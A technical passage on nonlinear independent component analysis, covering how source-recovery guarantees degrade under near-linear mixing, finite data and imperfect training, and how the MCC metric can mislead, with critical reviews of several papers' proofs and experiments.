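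Other functions remove the information about which source produced which value. Suppose two instruments measure the sum and product of the two machines' draws. Draws of (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give the reading (3, 2), so the readings determine the two values but not which machine drew which. A coordinate that returns the larger draw follows the first machine in some observations and the second in others. Relabelling the coordinates once cannot correct this, because the information about which machine drew which value is missing from each observation separately.

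### Mixing that is nearly linear or nearly isometric

Assumptions about real data hold at best approximately, and an exact theorem may not apply when its assumptions are only nearly met. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, argue that some identifiability results are brittle because the allowed functions can approximate false solutions, as with analytic mixing. They illustrate this with two Gaussian sources and a piecewise linear mixing function that approximates a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin. An exact rotation of this kind would not change the Gaussian distribution, so the mixed data have almost the same distribution as the sources. They started a variational autoencoder at the true mixing function and its inverse. Training moved the network away from this function to a simple rotation or reflection of the data,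 even though the theorem of Kivva and colleagues covers the function.

For mixing that is close to linear, they prove that recovery degrades gradually. The model is

x = A·s + η·h(s),

where A is an invertible matrix, h is a fixed nonlinear function and η is a small number. The sources are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and h(s) has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the sources. The analyst runs ordinary linear ICA, which first rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1. It then looks for directions that maximise or minimise the average of a contrast function G, such as the fourth power, of the data along that direction.

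Without the nonlinear term, the source directions are such extrema, under a condition on G and the sources. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that a small nonlinear term moves these extrema by an amount of order η. The resulting coordinates satisfy

MCC ≥ 1 − C·η²,

where C does not depend on η. The square arises because a small uncorrelated error hardly affects a correlation. If a coordinate equals s_1 + η·e, where e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with s_1, its correlation with s_1 is 1/√(1 + η²). This is 0.981 for η = 0.2 and 0.995 for η = 0.1, so an MCC of 0.995 is compatible with an error one tenth the size of the source.

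The error can contain both distortion and mixing. To first order, the extremum for one source moves towards the other sources by amounts proportional to η/α, where α measures how far that source is from Gaussian. If G is the fourth power, α is four times the source's excess kurtosis. A nearly Gaussian source is therefore much more sensitive to a slight nonlinearity.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and exactly independent sources, and it applies only to the extrema near the true source directions. Other extrema may exist, so an algorithm has to start close enough to the right ones. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that purely linear ICA has the same difficulty.

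The result extends to mixing that is nearly a local isometry, a function that preserves small distances. Θ measures the departure from isometry by combining the distance between the Jacobian and the nearest rotation with the same distance for its inverse, over the source range. A result from the mathematics of elastic materials shows that a map that is close to a rotation near every point, even if the rotation differs between points, must be close to a single rigid motion overall. The analyst therefore picks, from all models that fit the data, the one whose unmixing function is closest to isometric, and then applies linear ICA. The MCC is at least 1 − C·Θ² for small enough Θ.

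This guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the most nearly isometric of the models that fit the data, because arbitrarily bad false solutions may fit just as well. Finding that model is a difficult optimisation problem. Choosing it fixes the scale, since isometry excludes large componentwise distortions. The guarantee also requires a connected source range.

### Continuity of source separation

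*A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation* (Schell, 2023) considers several violations together. In a realistic version of the cocktail party problem, the signals are not independent because people talk to each other, the microphones receive slightly nonlinear mixtures of the voices, and the recordings contain noise. The question is whether the recovered voices get worse gradually or separation can break down suddenly.

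Schell treats robustness as continuity. He defines closeness between possible causes of a recording, where a cause consists of a distribution of source signals over time and a mixing function. A separation method is robust if it recovers nearly correct sources when the true cause is close to one the method assumes. To compare signals, Schell uses their signatures, which summarise a path by a sequence of iterated integrals. He constructs a separation method with explicit error bounds that apply to finite violations, not just infinitely small ones. The reference case is linear mixing, so the continuity holds around linear ICA and not around an arbitrary nonlinear mixture.

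### Do nearly equal data distributions imply nearly equal sources?

In general they do not, as the example with night-time variances of 2 and 2.1 showed. Recent work looks for additional conditions under which they do. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call a model ε-nearly identifiable if any two versions with the lowest possible loss give the same representation to within ε, after an allowed change such as a rotation.

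For networks whose outputs are identifiable and whose decoders change small distances by a factor of at most about 1 + L, the hidden representation is nearly identifiable up to a rigid motion, with an error ε proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root shrinks slowly, from 0.46 at L = 0.1 to 0.14 at L = 0.01. Applying linear ICA afterwards leaves only the order and signs of the components undetermined, with an error of at most K·ε + K′·ε² for constants K and K′.

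These results compare models that reach exactly the same lowest loss, not models that only come close to it. They also concern agreement between training runs, which Nelson and colleagues distinguish from agreement with the true sources. To show agreement with the true sources, they need a similar assumption about how the data arose.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* studies classifiers and language models with nearly equal distributions. Its counterexample places the inputs in clusters, one for each label, and gives every label a vector of length ρ. A second model rearranges the clusters and the label vectors together. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same label for every input, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them tends to zero, but their representations remain as different as before. The paper found a similar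 effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where some models with similar accuracy had very different representations.

Disagreement about labels to which both models assign very low probability barely affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper therefore defines another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. The representations are compared only up to certain invertible linear transformations, so even a distance of zero would not show that each coordinate corresponds to a single source.

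## Finite data and imperfect training

The separation theorem applies to a classifier that has reached the lowest possible loss on the full distribution of pairs (x, u). In practice, even if every assumption about the sources and the mixing holds, the classifier has a limited size, is trained on a limited number of observations and may not reach the lowest loss.

### What the theorems assume about the learner

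In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) list the ideal conditions assumed in identifiability results for this method: unlimited data, a network that can represent the exact difference log p(x | u) − log p(x), training that finds the global minimum of the loss, and a learned function h that is smooth and invertible.

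The consistency theorem for iVAE requires similar assumptions. The iVAE training objective equals the log-likelihood minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore assume unlimited data, an approximating family that contains the true posterior, and full maximisation over both the model and the approximation. If the family is too narrow, the divergence cannot reach zero, and training may select a wrong model with a simple posterior over the right model with a complicated one.

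The separation proof takes second derivatives of the score, so a score close to the best one is not enough for the proof to hold. Suppose the error in the score, as a function of two recovered coordinates, is 0.01·sin(100·y_1)·sin(100·y_2). This error never exceeds 0.01, but its mixed second derivative reaches 100. A theorem for finite data has to limit such errors.

### How leakage depends on the sample size

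Write n for the number of observations and d for the number of sources, and let v again give the true sources as functions of the recovered coordinates y. Lyu and Fu measure leakage between sources by the mixed second derivatives

γ_jk = (∂²v_1/∂y_j∂y_k, ..., ∂²v_d/∂y_j∂y_k),

with one such vector for each pair of coordinates. If v_1 = y_1 + 0.1·y_1·y_2, for example, the first entry of γ_12 is 0.1. If the sources are separated, every entry is zero.

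The converse, which Lyu and Fu also state, is false because the sources can remain mixed even if every entry is zero. For example, if v_1 = y_1 + y_2 and v_2 = y_1 − y_2, all the mixed derivatives are zero, but each source depends on both coordinates. The separation proof also requires the products (∂_jv_i)(∂_kv_i) to be zero, and here they are 1 and −1. The gap looks repairable, because Lyu and Fu solve for the products and the mixed derivatives together in their proof and so limit both.

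Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form

average of |γ_jk|² ≤ K · √(R_n + ν + α·√(ln(1/δ)/n)).

R_n is the complexity of the network class, measured by how well these networks can fit random labels on n observations. It shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the depth of the network and the size of its weights. The approximation error ν is the extra loss of the best network in the class compared with the ideal score. α is an upper limit on the size of the score, and K combines the remaining factors.

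The proof bounds the error in three steps. With n observations, the excess loss is of order 1/√n, apart from ν. Because the logistic loss is curved, the average squared error of the score is of the same order, so the score is accurate to about n^(−1/4). The second step estimates derivatives by comparing scores at points a distance t apart. A score error e adds an error of about e/t² to the derivative estimate, and the comparison itself adds an error proportional to t². The best choice of t gives a total error proportional to √e, or n^(−1/8). Finally, the linear equations of the separation proof turn this into a bound on the leakage, whose square shrinks like n^(−1/4).

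Halving the bound on the squared leakage takes 16 times as much data, and halving the bound on the leakage itself takes 256 times as much. Once R_n is well below ν, more data hardly helps, and only a more expressive network can lower the bound much further. But such a network also has a larger R_n, so the best network size depends on n.

K contains the factor 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix in the assumption of variability. In the earlier example with two Gaussian sources and five conditions, σ is 1 at the point y = (0, 0). If the means rose by only 0.1 instead of 1, σ would be 0.1 there and the bound would be 100 times larger. Because the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), offsetting that increase would take 100 million times as much data. The infinite-data theorem, by contrast, gives the same guarantee whether the conditions differ slightly or greatly.

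K also contains the factor (1 + e^α)/e^(α/2), because the logistic loss is almost flat where scores are extreme. This factor is 148 for α = 10 and about 22,000 for α = 20. The bound is therefore useful for showing which factors matter, but not for choosing a sample size.

Lyu and Fu tested the trade-off on two sources in five time frames, using networks with 4 to 512 units in each hidden layer. They scored recovery by mutual information, which componentwise distortion does not affect. With both 5,000 and 10,000 observations, recovery improved up to 64 units and then declined. In another experiment, which used a second view of the sources as the auxiliary variable, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 observations and at 256 with 10,000. One would expect this if more data can support a larger network. However, two sample sizes are too few to test the n^(−1/4) rate, and the networks used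 ReLU units, which lack the fourth derivatives that the theorem requires.

The same pattern appeared in recordings of brain activity from 14 electrodes. A simple classifier used five learned features to tell whether a person's eyes were open. Its test error fell as the networks grew to 128 units per layer, then rose as they grew further. This supports the trade-off for prediction but gives no evidence about separation, because the true sources are unknown.

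### A proposed formula for the sample size

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a much faster rate:

n = Θ((d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)).

The symbol Θ means that the required number of observations equals the expression in brackets up to constant factors. The error ε is 1 − MCC, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. The diversity Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source distributions in any two conditions. For ten sources, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and Δ = 1, the formula gives (10 + 3)/0.01 = 1,300, times an unknown constant. Halving the error would require four times as much data, and doubling Δ would halve the amount needed.

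Jiang aims to recover the sources up to order and signed scaling, but the separation theorem guarantees recovery only up to a broader class of transformations. For example, if a method returns s³ + s for a standard Gaussian source, the error stays at 0.15 however much data the analyst collects. The formula can hold only if something else, such as known source distributions, fixes the scale.

A positive Δ also does not guarantee separation. In the earlier example of two Gaussian sources where only the means change, Δ is 0.5, but the sources rotated by 45 degrees fit the data equally well. If the three conditions are equally common, the rotated pair has an MCC of 0.71, so an error of 0.29 is possible at any sample size.

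Jiang's proof of the upper bound has a gap. It requires the excess loss to shrink like d/n, but its last line drops a term proportional to √(d/n) from the inequality. With ten sources (d) and 10,000 observations (n), √(d/n) is about 32 times as large as d/n. Keeping the term makes the required sample size proportional to 1/ε⁴, the rate that Jiang set out to improve.

The lower bound is based on a set of possible problems that share one mixing function and differ only in whether each source's mean moves up or down. Because the MCC ignores signs, the inverse of the shared mixing function would score 1 on every problem without any data. This contradicts Jiang's argument that a high MCC requires working out all these directions, so the formula is better read as a conjecture than as a theorem.

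Jiang also ran simulations, whose results look excellent for two of the three predictions.

| Relationship | Prediction | Fitted result | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and number of sources | n proportional to d | n = 500·d | 1.000 |
| Sample size and diversity | n proportional to 1/Δ | n = 12,537/Δ − 222 | 0.999 |
| Error and sample size | ε proportional to n^(−0.5) | ε proportional to n^(−0.0014) | 0.005 |

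The last row shows the best of 15 training configurations. In the first six configurations, the error rose with more data. Increasing n from 500 to 10,000 would reduce the error by 78 per cent at the predicted exponent, but by 0.4 per cent at the best observed exponent.

This failure undermines the other two rows. Jiang obtained them by searching for the smallest sample that reduced the error to 0.10, and reports 5,000 observations for ten sources with Δ = 1. But in a separate experiment with the same values of n, d and Δ, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65. At an exponent of −0.0014, reducing an error of 0.5 to 0.1 would take about 10^499 times as much data. Jiang does not reconcile these results, so the paper's practical rule of n ≈ 500·d/Δ is not a safe guide.

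An error between 0.53 and 0.65 is also very poor. Jiang's formula for the MCC gives a lower average error, about 0.39, for a random rotation of ten uncorrelated sources with equal variances.

Jiang attributes the flat exponent to the difference between exact minimisation and stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network. The main evidence is that the error did fall with sample size when training began near the true solution, but only from 0.576 to 0.513, an exponent of −0.04. Oddly, networks that started near the solution ended with errors above 0.5, and longer training made the errors larger. Both observations would make sense if the training objective did not have its optimum at the true sources.

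### Sources that split when classes barely overlap

Sorrenson and colleagues found a more specific failure in synthetic experiments with GIN, their invertible network. They drew two Gaussian sources in five classes, with means between −5 and 5 and variances between 0.5 and 3. They added eight dimensions of weak noise and passed all ten dimensions through a random invertible network. GIN received the ten observed variables and the class labels, but not the number of sources.

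GIN converged reliably and gave a large standard deviation to exactly two coordinates when the classes overlapped enough. When they barely overlapped, it tended to split one source across two or more coordinates, so one coordinate might vary with the source in some classes and another in the rest.

The theorem rules this out because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so with unlimited data every class fills the gaps. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the distance between the classes. If two classes have variance 1 and means 4 apart, 2.3 per cent of each class lies beyond the midpoint. If the means are 10 apart, only about one observation in 3.5 million from each class is expected to lie there. Sorrenson and colleagues found that more samples could prevent the split if the gap was not too large.

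Jiang's formula therefore omits a drawback of well-separated classes. Moving their means further apart always increases Δ, so the formula predicts that less data is needed, but GIN needed more.

Too low a learning rate also made GIN split sources, because training got stuck in a poor local optimum. Too little data produces the same symptom, so an analyst who finds an unexpected extra coordinate should try retraining with a higher learning rate as well as collecting more data.

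GIN succeeded with three classes, although the theory requires five, but it had the same trouble when the classes were far apart. This result doesn't establish that three classes are enough in general, because the experiment drew the means and variances at random, and particular values could still allow a false solution.

### When the segments are too easy to classify

In the 2020 test by Khemakhem and colleagues where time-contrastive learning failed and iVAE did not, the classification task was too easy. The variances of the two sources, s_1 and s_2, changed at random between segments. The mean of s_1 was always 0, while the mean of s_2 took a different value in each segment, with the values spaced 2 apart. The first observed variable was a nonlinear mixture of both sources, and the second was s_2 itself.

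To see why time-contrastive learning did not unmix them, suppose there are only two segments and the mean of s_2 is 0 in one and 8 in the other, with variance 1 in both. A classifier that looks only at x_2 and splits the range at 4 makes about 3 mistakes in 100,000 observations. Information about s_1 could improve its predictions only slightly, so unmixing x_1 would barely lower the training loss. The theorem does not predict this failure because it assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation, under which even that slight improvement would count.

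This shortcut does not work for iVAE, which also has to model how x_1 varies within each segment. The result also held in a second task, finding which of two observed variables causes the other. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary data, but when the segments were easy to tell apart, only iVAE still found the right causal direction.

Time-contrastive learning still classified the segments far better than chance, which suggests that poor optimisation was not the cause. Easy classification may be only part of the explanation, because the mean and variance of s_2 both changed. This gave s_2 two sufficient statistics, but the basic theorem for time-contrastive learning allows only one per source.

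An analyst with real data cannot compute the MCC, so it matters whether the training objective reveals such failures. Classification accuracy did not reveal them, but Khemakhem and colleagues found that iVAE's objective was a better guide. Across different network sizes and learning rates, models with a higher objective value also recovered the sources more accurately. In simulated data with 80 observed variables and 15 sources, the objective's rapid improvement ended at about 15 hidden variables, which indicated the right number. These checks used data that met the model's assumptions. Where two models fit equally well, as with s and s³ + s, the objective cannot distinguish them.

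### Repeated runs and a real test system

Retraining from different random starting points shows how much a result depends on chance in training. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) did this in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They tested methods for causal representation learning, a related field in which the hidden variables may influence one another. Their test system, whose hidden variables are known, is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the polarisers.

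One method learns from data sets in which the experimenters intervene on one variable at a time. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images and trained it from five random starting points. They then repeated the test with images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| Images | MCC, mean and standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 ± 0.054 |
| Simulated | 0.891 ± 0.005 |

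On the real images, the method also returned very different causal graphs from run to run. A network trained with the true values could predict all five variables, so the images contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. The strength of the camera noise depends on the polariser angles, so the noise is not simply added to the image.

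A method that compares several views of the same variables failed in another way. It did not separate the two polariser angles, even though one view contained a sensor reading that matched the second angle almost perfectly. None of the tested methods recovered the hidden variables consistently, and most already failed on simulated data. These methods are not the ones in the nonlinear ICA theorems, so the benchmark does not test those theorems directly. It does show that a good score on a method's own synthetic data may predict little about how the method performs on a simple real system.

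Consistent runs do not prove success either. The simulated runs differed by only 0.005, but they all fell well short of 1. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues separate agreement between runs from agreement with the true sources. In *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make its outputs independent, without an auxiliary variable. Over 90 simulated trials, its similarity to the true sources was 0.89 ± 0.01, compared with 0.84 for the best linear methods. Independence alone does not identify nonlinear sources, so this consistency may not carry over to other mixtures.

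MCC can be misleading when data are limited. Joshi and colleagues show that an encoder whose outputs are pure noise has an expected MCC of roughly √(2·ln m/n), where m is the number of outputs and n is the number of observations. This is a negligible 0.03 with 10 outputs and 5,000 observations, but 0.26 with 1,000 outputs and 200 observations. The second value is close to the score on the real tunnel images, although that experiment used far too many images for chance to explain its result.

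Correlated sources inflate the MCC at any sample size. If two sources with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, the coordinates s_1 + 0.5·s_2 and 0.5·s_1 + s_2 have an MCC of 0.99, even though each mixes both sources. With independent sources, the same coordinates would have an MCC of 0.89. Comparing a result with a random encoder's MCC reveals inflation from small samples but not from correlated sources. To detect the latter, the analyst also needs the MCC of deliberately mixed coordinates on the same data.
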